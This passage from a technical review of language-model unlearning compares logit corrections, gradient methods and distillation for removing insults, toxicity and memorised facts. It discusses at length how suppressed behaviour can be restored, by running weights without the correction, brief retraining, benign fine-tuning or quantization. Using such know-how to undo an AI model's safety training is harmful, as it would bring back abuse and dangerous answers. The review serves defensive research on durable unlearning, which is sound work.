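The right amount of forgetting also changes, because it does no harm if a model's unusually low chance of insulting people reveals that it was trained not to. Without the privacy score, the best α in Merchant and Levy's tests rises from 1.5 to about 3.5, and the model loses 11% of its utility. That loss might be acceptable for a chatbot that tends to abuse its users.

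TOFU also counts some answers as successes that would be failures in a chatbot. After unlearning with ULD, Ji and colleagues asked the model for books by Takashi Nakamura, one of the forgotten authors. It made up "The Embedded Eclipse" and "Kaleidoscope City". A retrained model also invents titles, so doing the same improves the unlearned model's forget quality. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a fluent, made-up answer could be worse than the one the developer wanted to remove.

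When Maini and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a retain loss, answers about the other invented authors got worse first, then those about real authors, while answers about general facts hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found the same order. Unlearning insults would therefore probably damage closely related abilities first, such as recognising abuse. Neither benchmark tests these abilities, so a model could become useless to a content moderator without losing any of its utility score on TOFU.

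## Whether the behaviour is removed or only suppressed

An unlearning method removes a behaviour if nobody with the model's weights can easily restore it. It only suppresses the behaviour if the deployed system no longer shows it but the weights can still produce it.

How much retraining would show that a behaviour was only suppressed depends on the behaviour. A model that had never been trained on insults could probably learn to insult people from a few examples, because it would already have learned the grammar and most of the words. A fair standard for removal is that restoring the behaviour should take about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Yoon and colleagues recommend making this comparison with a retrained model, but nobody has such a model for insults.

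### The argument against logit correction

The argument that logit-level unlearning removes nothing has three premises:

1. The correction leaves the main model's weights unchanged.
2. Anyone who holds those weights can run the model without the correction.
3. Without the correction, the model behaves as it did before.

All three are true of ULD, DExperts, offset unlearning and the other logit methods, so the conclusion holds for them. In the burglary example, switching off the correction immediately restores the harmful token's original probability of 67%, without any training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classes logit methods as "behavioral suppression".

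However, this argument matters in practice only if someone who wants the harmful behaviour can get the weights. It also favours gradient-based unlearning only if changing the weights actually removes the behaviour rather than only suppressing it.

### Closed and released weights

Suppression may be enough for a company that serves a model only through its own interface. The company controls every step of generation and users never have the weights, so they can't switch the correction off. An insult that the model never produces hurts nobody, even if the model could produce it. Yoon and colleagues define unlearning strictly, but even they agree that not answering is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs. They consider it insufficient when the influence of the data itself has to be removed, or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model.

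Suppression also relies on the company's security and software. The old behaviour would return in full if a thief or a member of staff obtained the weights and ran them without the auxiliary, or if a new product left the auxiliary out. A change to the weights, by contrast, is present in every copy made afterwards.

Once a developer releases the weights, the defence fails because anyone can run the main model without the auxiliary. Doing so takes no training and hardly any skill. If the auxiliary is a toxic reference model, the developer has also published a model built to misbehave. The correction would still help users who don't want their chatbot to insult them, but it would not stop anyone who wants harmful answers.

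### Testing whether forgotten facts are still in the weights

Several researchers doubt that gradient-based methods do much better. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because these methods lower the probability of chosen outputs without guaranteeing a match to a retrained model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) also calls them suppression, and reports that on TOFU their KL divergence from the retrained model was 0.7 to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for task vectors and a related method. However, even a close match in outputs doesn't show what someone could recover from the weights.

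*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test of whether unlearned information is still in the weights. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of many historical events. The researchers retrain it on the correct years for four fifths of the events, then ask about the rest. Knowing the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another, so accuracy on the remaining events should stay low if the weights no longer contain their years. If accuracy jumps, the model still had the information, and the retraining only made it answer again.

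Their formal definition of removal is stricter than the one about cheap recovery. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The correct answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

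Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the new training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, even though gradient ascent and RMU had lowered accuracy substantially.

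Guessing slightly inflates the 88% recovery rate, but most of the information was still there. On questions with four options, a model that had forgotten everything would still get 25% right. If the original model got 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%, which would leave the model with about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, the new training still brought back most of the forgotten years. It also often recovered the information in models that had unlearned without any retain term. Unlearning can therefore badly damage a model without removing the information it targets.

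The result was different for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those two methods had removed almost all of that knowledge. This suggests that TOFU, which also uses facts taught by fine-tuning, makes unlearning look more durable than it would be for something learned in pretraining, such as how to insult people.

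Some trace of the forgotten answers can survive even on TOFU. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the forget set again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly recovered the answers. The retrained model learned them more slowly from the same data, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept some trace of them.

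In an essay on the experiments, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training than to the removal of information. A commenter objected that perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, which a little related training would quickly fill. Roger replied that such a hole would offer little protection if an attacker could fill it so easily. Roger is right for safety purposes, because how hard the facts are to recover matters more than whether they were technically still present.

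A low recovery rate on this test doesn't prove removal, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs independent facts, which is a more serious limit for harmful behaviour. Deeb and Roger point out that it can't easily measure a capability such as coding. It can't easily measure insulting people either, because training on some insults teaches a model to produce others.

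### Forgetting that ordinary training undoes

A model can sometimes recover forgotten knowledge without being retrained on it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) trained models on paragraphs that discussed a forgotten concept but left out the answers to the test questions. For RMU and a newer method, CRISP, accuracy on those questions had finished recovering by the second pass through the paragraphs.

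Even harmless training on another subject can bring back unlearned behaviour. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten answers returned after training on similarly phrased text about different people, but not after training on text about the same people in another format. The model had apparently unlearned a way of answering along with the facts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that had learned logical clauses, where training on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost directly back along the path they had taken during erasure.

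This matters even to developers who don't expect an attack. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for a call centre might accidentally restore the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues also cite evidence that forgotten information can return after quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A logit correction would still act on a fine-tuned or quantized model, although the developer fitted it to the original model.

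### Why behaviour changes before representations

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how a behaviour can vanish while the model keeps what supports it. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar whose rules gave several interchangeable ways to express each symbol, like synonyms. They then deleted half of these rules and continued training on sequences that used only the other half.

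The deleted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero, but the models' internal representations changed only after orders of magnitude more training. In between, the models could still detect a deleted rule in the preceding text and use it to predict what came next. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model that learned two languages and then continued training on one.

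The behaviour changed because training pushed directly against it, while the representations decayed through the accumulated noise of many small updates. The behaviour took time inversely proportional to the learning rate to change, and the representations took time inversely proportional to its square to decay. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay. A retain term that keeps an unlearned model close to the original may likewise protect the knowledge the model is supposed to lose, though this can't fully explain why knowledge survives unlearning, since Deeb and Roger often recovered facts from models unlearned without one.

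Luo and colleagues left the deleted rules out of the new training data, so their experiment is more like training on good answers than gradient ascent. For insults, an intermediate state in which the model stops producing them but still represents them looks desirable, because a content moderator needs a model that understands abuse. Erasing the representations as well might make the behaviour harder to restore, but the model could lose that understanding.

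### Toxicity after further training

REPO accepts that risk by making toxic and harmless continuations hard to tell apart in the model's activations. Sepahvand and colleagues checked how long the improvement lasted by giving each detoxified model a small amount of further training on toxic text. The table shows the average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts afterwards, and how much of the original reduction the training had undone. Before any detoxification, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.51 and Gemma 2B scored 0.49:

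| Method | GPT-2 Medium, score | Reduction undone | Gemma 2B, score | Reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.29 | 29% | 0.26 | 15% |
| DPO | 0.36 | 46% | 0.30 | 25% |
| NPO | 0.38 | 52% | 0.46 | 47% |
| RMU | 0.46 | 67% | 0.58 | 172% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.68 | 191% | 0.40 | None |

REPO ended with the lowest score on both models. A figure above 100% means the model became more toxic than before detoxification. The improvement from circuit breakers on Gemma 2B lasted, but it had been small. Further training on harmless text mostly had little effect, although it raised the toxicity of the DPO version of Gemma 2B as much as training on toxic text did.

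Training on toxic text would presumably make the original model more toxic too, but Sepahvand and colleagues don't report by how much. Without that comparison, the table can't distinguish toxicity that detoxification had hidden from toxicity that the models newly learned. It does show that REPO's improvement was harder to undo than the others.

Even REPO left some toxic behaviour recoverable in GPT-2 Medium. When the researchers cancelled the average difference between the activations of the detoxified and original models, without changing any weights, the detoxified model's toxicity rose from 0.21 to 0.31. The same intervention had almost no effect on Gemma 2B. The tests of retained ability covered fluency and general knowledge but not the recognition of insults, so it is unknown whether REPO makes the models worse at moderation.

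### More selective updates

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, ran hundreds of small experiments to find unlearning methods whose effects last. Nearly every method raised the loss on the forget set, but further training usually restored the old performance immediately.

Most unlearning methods damage useful abilities and then use a retain term to repair them. MUDMAN is designed to avoid the damage in the first place. It applies the unlearning update to a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient for that weight have the same sign. For example, if raising a weight would make the model worse on the forget set but would also harm its other abilities, the unlearning update leaves that weight unchanged.

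MUDMAN also regularly trains a copy of the model to relearn the forget set, computes the unlearning gradient on that copy and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning deactivates harmful parts of the network, so gradients can no longer reach them. Relearning reactivates those parts in the copy, so unlearning can keep eroding them.

MUDMAN resisted relearning 40% better than TAR, the strongest earlier method, and most of the improvement came from the selective updates. The comparison used a simplified version of TAR, and the largest model had only about a billion weights. One task was to unlearn Python programming, which makes the result more relevant to behaviour than if every task had tested facts. But every model received a fixed amount of relearning, so the experiments don't show what an attacker could recover with more training.

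### No guarantee from missing information

Removing all the relevant information from a model does not guarantee that recovery will be slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a model whose weights and outputs reveal nothing about the forbidden answers, but which can learn them in a single training step.

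Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. They give identical answers and contain the same information, but they respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues examined a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data. It relearned the subject more slowly than an unfiltered version, but this advantage almost vanished when the researchers rewrote its weights in an equivalent form. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights could make that model the slower of the two.

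A model can also retain information about a harmful behaviour that seems to have gone. In one illustration, the model is a single number that starts at 0. Training on one harmful example moves it halfway towards either +1 or −1, and each harmless example then halves it. After five harmless examples, the number is about 0.016 from zero and the model's prediction is almost neutral, but one can still tell from the number's sign which harmful answer the model learned.

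A developer who releases weights therefore can't conclude that the model is safe just by measuring the information in them. Deeb and Roger's test remains useful for detecting hidden facts, but anyone who makes a claim about how hard the behaviour is to recover has to specify which kinds of further training the claim covers.

Some harmful abilities don't depend on forbidden information. Roger points out in an essay that removing such information can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge, such as how locks work, to a bad purpose. Removal also can't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt.

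### Deletion requests and the toxic reference model

Bogen and colleagues point out that a person who asks a company to delete their data may not care what its chatbot says. Lawyers are still debating whether and how the right to erasure, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, applies to trained models as well as to stored data, though researchers often assume that it does. If a law does require removal from the training data, Bogen and colleagues expect suppression would probably not be enough. They count most methods that change a trained model's weights as suppression too, so gradient ascent would be no more likely to satisfy such a law than a logit correction.

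ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding each keep an auxiliary model trained on the forget set. If the forget set is someone's medical records, a company that uses one of these methods to answer a deletion request has made and kept a second model that contains them.

Huang and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that put examples of the forgotten data in the prompt. The developer must keep a growing list of sensitive information, which they argue violates privacy rules and defeats the purpose of unlearning. Offset unlearning needs no such list, but the main model still contains the original data.

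Bogen and colleagues see a wider dilemma, since a filter can block pictures of Spiderman only if it has learned what Spiderman looks like. The dilemma is much less serious for insults, because people usually have no legal right to make a company forget an insult, and the company needs examples of abuse to test its chatbot anyway. The stored model is then mainly a security risk.

### What an auditor can inspect

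Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a company should be able to give evidence that it has honoured a deletion request. They compare the original model with the unlearned one on each text, using the average gap

G = (1/n) · Σ_t [ln p_original(t) − ln p_unlearned(t)]

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the answer and p is the probability each model gives to token t. If the original gives every token a probability of 80% and the unlearned model gives it 2%, the gap is about 3.7. If the unlearned model gives it 75%, the gap is only 0.06. The audit score is the probability that a randomly chosen forget example has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retain example, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

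Logit methods do not change the main model's weights, so the gap measured in this audit is zero for every text. An auditor could calculate the gap from the corrected probabilities instead, but that would be evidence about the running system rather than the weights, and the company could switch the correction off after the audit.

Changed weights are better evidence that a company did something, but they don't prove removal. RMU scored 0.999 on TOFU-10% with an 8-billion-weight model, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretrained facts RMU was supposed to have removed. Tiwary and colleagues also give models with low audit scores extra training that directly widens the gap, which guarantees a better score without showing that the data has been removed. Their complete system still generates its answers from the original model.

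Cryptographic records, another form of proof, can show that a company ran a particular algorithm, but Tiwary and colleagues cite work in which researchers forged a training history by reordering the data. The audit gap could also create a privacy risk, because someone who obtained the weights might use it to extract the data that a person had asked the company to delete. Tiwary and colleagues therefore assume that the weights stay confidential, and warn that models with released weights would need different safeguards.

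## Training a logit edit into the weights

A logit correction has to be applied every time the model generates an answer, and anyone who runs the model without it gets the original behaviour. Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities, can build the correction into the weights. The teacher is the original model with corrected logits, and the student starts as an uncorrected copy of the original. If training succeeds, the student produces the corrected probabilities by itself, and the developer can delete any auxiliary models used to compute the correction.

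Let t(i) be the teacher's probability for token i and p(i) the student's. The loss for one position in the text is

−Σ_i t(i) · ln p(i)

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, except that the target spreads probability over the whole vocabulary instead of putting it all on one token. The target therefore specifies how likely each replacement for the unwanted token should be, which gradient ascent doesn't do.

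### Why a fixed target lets training stop

The slope of this loss with respect to the student's logit for token i is p(i) − t(i), so its magnitude shrinks as the student approaches the target and is zero when the two match. The loss equals KL(t ‖ p) plus a constant that depends only on the target. Since KL(t ‖ p) can't be negative, the loss can't fall below that constant.

Suppose the developer makes a target for "You are such a" by subtracting 3 from the logit of "idiot", which lowers the word's probability from 24.5% to 1.6%. With steps of size 1 acting directly on the logits, gradient ascent and distillation compare as follows:

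| Steps | Ascent: probability | Ascent: next push | Distillation: probability | Distillation: next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% | 0.76 | 24.5% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.92 | 17.7% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 11.7% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.00 | 9.0% | 0.07 |
| Limit | 0% | 1.00 | 1.6% | 0 |

Distillation is slower, but it does much less harm if a developer trains for too long. This limit on the harm applies only to the training texts, so the student can match its target on all of them and still lose abilities elsewhere.

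### Editing the model's own logits

In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the target as in this example. At each position in a forget text, they subtract a constant γ from the original model's logit for the actual next token. They then train a copy of the model on the resulting probabilities. The method needs no auxiliary model, and its basic form uses no retain set.

Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides its odds by e^γ. At γ = 3, the odds fall by a factor of about 20, which lowers a token at 24.5% to about 1.6% but a memorised token only from 99.9% to 98%. At γ = 10, the memorised token would fall to about 4%.

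Dong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights, using passages it had memorised. In the table, "copied" is the share of three-token sequences in the model's continuations that match the original passage. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, with higher scores better:

| Method | Copied | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
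| Original model | 20.2% | 0.72 | 0.04 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 9.2% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 10.5 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.99 | 3.4 |
| NPO, moderate | 11.4% | 0.69 | 0.08 | 26.5 |
| NPO, strong | 3.8% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 17.7 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 11.1% | 0.67 | 0.01 | 32.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 1.9% | 0.45 | 0.01 | 65.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 1.3% | 0.44 | 0.01 | 64.6 |

NPO matched UNDIAL at moderate strength but collapsed at higher strength. Tripling UNDIAL's γ from 10 to 30 changed little, since the target already gave most of the memorised tokens a probability near zero. UNDIAL still harmed the text, nearly quadrupling its perplexity. Gradient ascent had the lowest perplexity only because its output repeated endlessly, and repetition is easy to predict.

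On the news articles of MUSE, UNDIAL kept its score for retained knowledge above 0.4 through a series of unlearning requests, while the baselines fell close to zero. But other researchers' results show that a bounded loss doesn't guarantee that a model retains its other knowledge. Merchant and Levy tuned UNDIAL's learning rate on TOFU and found no loss of utility. Tiwary and colleagues used γ = 30, no retain term and a learning rate two and a half times as high. After their model was trained to forget 10 authors, its replies about the other authors contained only 16% of the facts they should have.

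Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove the need to choose γ. They give the forgotten token a probability of 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and leave the other logits alone. If the forgotten token is number k, its new logit is

z̃_k = ln [ Σ_{i≠k} exp(z_i) / (V − 1) ]

which is the logarithm of the average of exp(z_i) over the other tokens. With 32,000 tokens, 1/V is about 0.003%. (The three-token example is too small to illustrate this, because 1/V would be 33% and "idiot" would become more likely.)

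Unilogit also recalculates the target at every step from the current model, not from the frozen initial model. The forgotten token's target probability is always 1/V, but the proportions among the other tokens can drift as the model changes. Vasilev and colleagues reason that good unlearning moves the model towards a retrained one, so the current model should supply better targets than the original. In their measurements on MUSE, the targets did get closer to the retrained model's output during training. If training went wrong, however, the damage would enter the targets too.

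They also reverse the order of the KL divergence, putting the student first. This penalises remaining confidence in the forgotten token much more heavily. If the student still gives that token a 90% probability, the usual order, KL(t ‖ p), gives a loss of about 2.3, while KL(p ‖ t) gives about 9.0. The reversed order led to better forgetting in their tests.

These are their results on MUSE News with Llama 2 7B. All the unlearning methods had a KL retain term:

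| Method | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained model | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4, ten times the learning rate | 21.2 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | 50.9 |

Unilogit offers the best trade-off here, but it closed only about a third of the gap between the original and retrained models' knowledge of the articles meant to be forgotten. Its privacy leakage barely changed, from −99.81 before unlearning to −99.75 after, so an attacker could still recognise the articles as training data.

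The gap between the methods was wider on facts about famous people, which Llama 3.1 8B had learned in pretraining. Unilogit lowered the score on the people to be forgotten from 68.4 to 20.4, while the score on related knowledge fell from 77.5 to 65.7. UNDIAL lowered the first score only to 57.2, with a similar loss of related knowledge. NPO lowered it to 19.3, but its score on related knowledge fell slightly further, to 60.0.

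Unilogit can also seriously damage knowledge the model should keep, depending on the setting. In a test on product listings from an online marketplace, one setting made the model forget a seller's listings almost completely and lowered its recall of similar listings only slightly, from 80.8 to 78.2. Another setting lowered that recall to 25.8.

Both methods edit only the token that appears in the forget text. If the text contains "idiot", the target redistributes that token's probability among all the other tokens, including equally offensive synonyms. This matters more for insults, which have many substitutes, than for dates or names.

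### Distilling the correction from auxiliary models

An auxiliary model trained on abuse would recognise the synonyms as well, and distillation can transfer its correction too. Merchant and Levy use their linear Divergence Decoding system, with its main model and two small auxiliaries, as a frozen teacher. They train a copy of the main model to match it on the forget set, with the loss

T² · KL(p_T ‖ t_T)

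where p_T and t_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T. A temperature above 1 makes the less likely tokens count for more, and the factor T² keeps the gradients at a similar size. There is no separate retain term, although one of the auxiliaries has learned the retain set.

On TOFU, the distilled model scored 0.73 overall, compared with 0.78 when the correction ran during generation. The best gradient-based competitors, NPO and RMU, scored 0.67. The distilled model kept 95% of the original model's utility. Good settings were easy to find on TOFU but harder on MUSE.

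To check whether distillation only adjusts the final layers, Merchant and Levy also calculated the gradients of the distillation loss without updating the model. The gradients ran through the whole network and were largest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. This shows where training would start to change the weights, but not whether it would remove the facts.

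The Leak@K benchmark tests whether unlearned facts reappear when someone asks repeatedly. A model that samples its answers may omit a fact most of the time and still reveal it occasionally. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of revealing the fact, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is about 63%. On this benchmark, the distilled model leaked no more than a retrained model did, and the undistilled corrections also did well.

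That is good evidence that unlearning changed more than the most likely answer. But repeated sampling doesn't change the weights, so it can't show how quickly further training would bring the facts back. Also, the model learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

Distillation with an auxiliary model can damage related knowledge. Vasilev and colleagues tested RKLD, which makes its targets with the same correction as *Who's Harry Potter?*. In the test on famous people, RKLD lowered the forget score to 28.1, but it also lowered the score on related knowledge from 77.5 to 33.4.

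Behaviour poses a further difficulty, because a correction applied during generation acts on every prompt, whereas the student learns it only from the training texts. A student that has learned to avoid insults in forum quarrels may still produce them in a poem. The developer would therefore need a wide range of training prompts, including harmless ones. With good auxiliaries, the correction on harmless prompts is close to zero, so the teacher's output is nearly the same as the original model's. Training on those prompts would act as a retain term.

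The teacher doesn't need auxiliary models if a prompt can make it refuse. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate the logits of a teacher prompted to refuse. The training requires only the unwanted questions, not written answers. This is attractive for burglary advice because the student learns what to say instead.

### Passing the correction on as text

All these methods need the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, avoid this by turning the correction into ordinary text, on which a developer can train any model. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to make a toxic model. They then generated text by favouring tokens with a high score

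s(x) = ln p_base(x) − ln p_toxic(x)

and excluding any token less than a tenth as likely as the base model's top choice. This produced 640 passages of up to 256 tokens each.

Their argument for why this text should reduce toxicity starts from the toxic model's task vector, τ = θ_toxic − θ_base, or toxic vector for short. Let g(x) be the gradient of ln p_base(x), the direction in which the weights should move to make text x more likely. If the change in weights is small, a first-order approximation gives

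ln p_toxic(x) ≈ ln p_base(x) + τ · g(x)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Substituting this into the score gives

s(x) ≈ −τ · g(x)

One training step on x, with learning rate η, changes the weights by η · g(x). A high score therefore means that the step has a large component pointing away from the toxic direction. The effect resembles subtracting the toxic vector from the weights, but the developer never handles the vector. (The last line of the paper's appendix loses the minus sign, which is evidently a slip.)

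In a model with two weights and toxic direction τ = (1, 0), a text with gradient (−2, 1) has a score of 2. A training step with η = 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.2, 0.1), mostly away from toxicity. A text with gradient (−2, 30) has the same score, but training on it moves the weights almost entirely perpendicular to τ. The score measures only movement away from the toxic direction, not the text's other effects on the model.

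The approximation could also fail because neither change in the weights is small. Making the toxic model took nearly 19,000 training steps. The detoxifying training took 3,000 or 5,000 steps, about 38 or 63 passes through the 640 passages, whereas the argument covers a single step, and the gradients change during training. Lu and colleagues also used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so even the first step may not follow g(x). The toxic vector belongs to GPT-2, so the argument doesn't directly explain why the text should work on Llama 2. For that, Lu and colleagues rely on earlier findings that synthetic training data can transfer between models, and on their own experiments.

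The experiments included a useful control, fine-tuning on text sampled from plain GPT-2 XL with no toxic model involved. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. The prompts concerned people with disabilities, a group left out of the toxic model's training data:

| Model | Untreated | Plain GPT-2 text | DExperts, anti-expert only | UniDetox, low learning rate | UniDetox, high learning rate |
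|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41 | 35 | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 82 | 59 | 65 | 56 | 17 |
| Falcon-7B | 53 | 40 | 25 | 39 | 27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49 | 47 | 35 | 45 | 26 |

At the low learning rate, training on UniDetox text reduced toxicity barely more than training on plain GPT-2 text, so most of the reduction probably comes from training on bland text of any kind. At the high learning rate, UniDetox produced a large reduction that plain text didn't match, though the plain-text run was shorter, at 2,000 steps. The high rate also made the output more repetitive and lowered Llama 2's MMLU score from 41.7% to 36.3%.

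The chat version of Llama 2, which already had safety training, benefited less. On the same prompts, toxicity fell from 26% to 13% at the high learning rate but rose to 30% at the low one. Its MMLU score fell by at least seven points at both rates, evidently because the training text came from an old, weaker model.

### Using the unlearned model as a veto

GapVeil, published by Tiwary and colleagues in November 2026, combines the approaches the other way round. A gradient-based method produces an unlearned model, which is used only to check answers. The original model drafts each answer, and the software compares the probabilities that the two models give it. If the original model gives the draft a much higher probability, the draft probably contains forgotten material and the software rejects it. The software usually measures this difference with the same average gap that Tiwary and colleagues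 propose for audits.

Ideally, the system would produce the original model's answers with the rejected ones removed:

π(y) ∝ p_original(y) if the gap for y is at most τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is now the rejection threshold. Drawing drafts until one passes would achieve this exactly, but if only 2% of drafts pass, it takes 50 attempts on average. GapVeil instead bans the content words of each rejected draft from the next one. If the model first answers that an author writes historical fiction, the next draft can't contain "historical" or "fiction". After three redrafts, the software returns the draft with the smallest gap, even if it is still above the threshold.

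Damage to the unlearned model matters much less because the original model writes the text. Tiwary and colleagues applied GapVeil to eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors, using a model with 8 billion weights. Methods with a weak audit signal first received extra training. The average share of retained facts in the answers rose from 63% to 96%. For UNDIAL, it rose from 49% to 98%, and forgetting also improved.

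On MUSE News, forgetting also improved, but the average score for retained facts fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The articles to forget and to retain share many names and phrases, so the software rejected good answers too. Harmful requests could cause the same problem, because police advice on locks and advice to a burglar use much the same words. Banning the words of a rejected draft might also just lead the model to rephrase the advice.

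Like a logit correction, GapVeil can't protect a model whose weights are public. It also needs two full-sized models. If scoring a token takes about as much computation as generating one, an answer accepted at the first attempt takes twice the usual amount, and one that needs all three redrafts takes eight times the usual amount.

### When distillation pays for itself

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A main model with N weights therefore needs 2N operations, and two auxiliaries with n weights each raise this to

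2N + 2 · 2n = 2(N + 2n)

which gives the increase of 2n/N mentioned earlier. With a main model of 70 billion weights and auxiliaries of 1 billion each, the cost rises from 140 billion to 144 billion operations per token, or about 3%. Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations of models and found increases close to the formula. Users would hardly notice a delay if the auxiliaries run in parallel on their own processors. In most of these set-ups, answers took less than 0.1% longer.

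*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the need to keep several models in memory as a drawback of such corrections. The extra memory is modest when the auxiliary models are small. At two bytes per weight, the two in this example add 4 gigabytes to the main model's 140.

Distillation removes the running cost but requires training the large model. Training takes about 6N operations per token, and the auxiliaries need another 4n to supply the targets. If the forget set has D tokens and training makes e passes through it, Merchant and Levy calculate that distillation is cheaper once the system has processed more than

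I = (6N + 4n) · e · D / 4n = e · D · (3N/2n + 1)

tokens in use. Both options need trained auxiliaries, so that cost cancels out.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the factor in brackets is 106. With a forget set of 1 million tokens and ten passes, the break-even point is 1.06 billion tokens, or about 2 million exchanges of 500 tokens. The formula leaves out the compute needed to run the frozen main model to produce the teacher's logits. This adds 2N operations per training token and raises the factor to 141, unless the developer stores those logits after one pass.

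A popular chatbot would pass either figure within days, but a bank testing one trading strategy might never reach it. With a main model of 8 billion weights and the same auxiliaries, Merchant and Levy's factor is only 13, because the auxiliaries take up a larger share of the compute needed to run the system.

A 3% difference in computation may be too small to decide whether to distil the correction into the weights. A developer who expects frequent new unlearning requests may prefer to keep the correction separate, because it is then easy to change or withdraw, and because distillation reduced accuracy somewhat on TOFU. A developer who plans to release the weights has to distil or use another method that changes them. One who has trained a toxic reference model may also want to distil, so that the reference model can be deleted.
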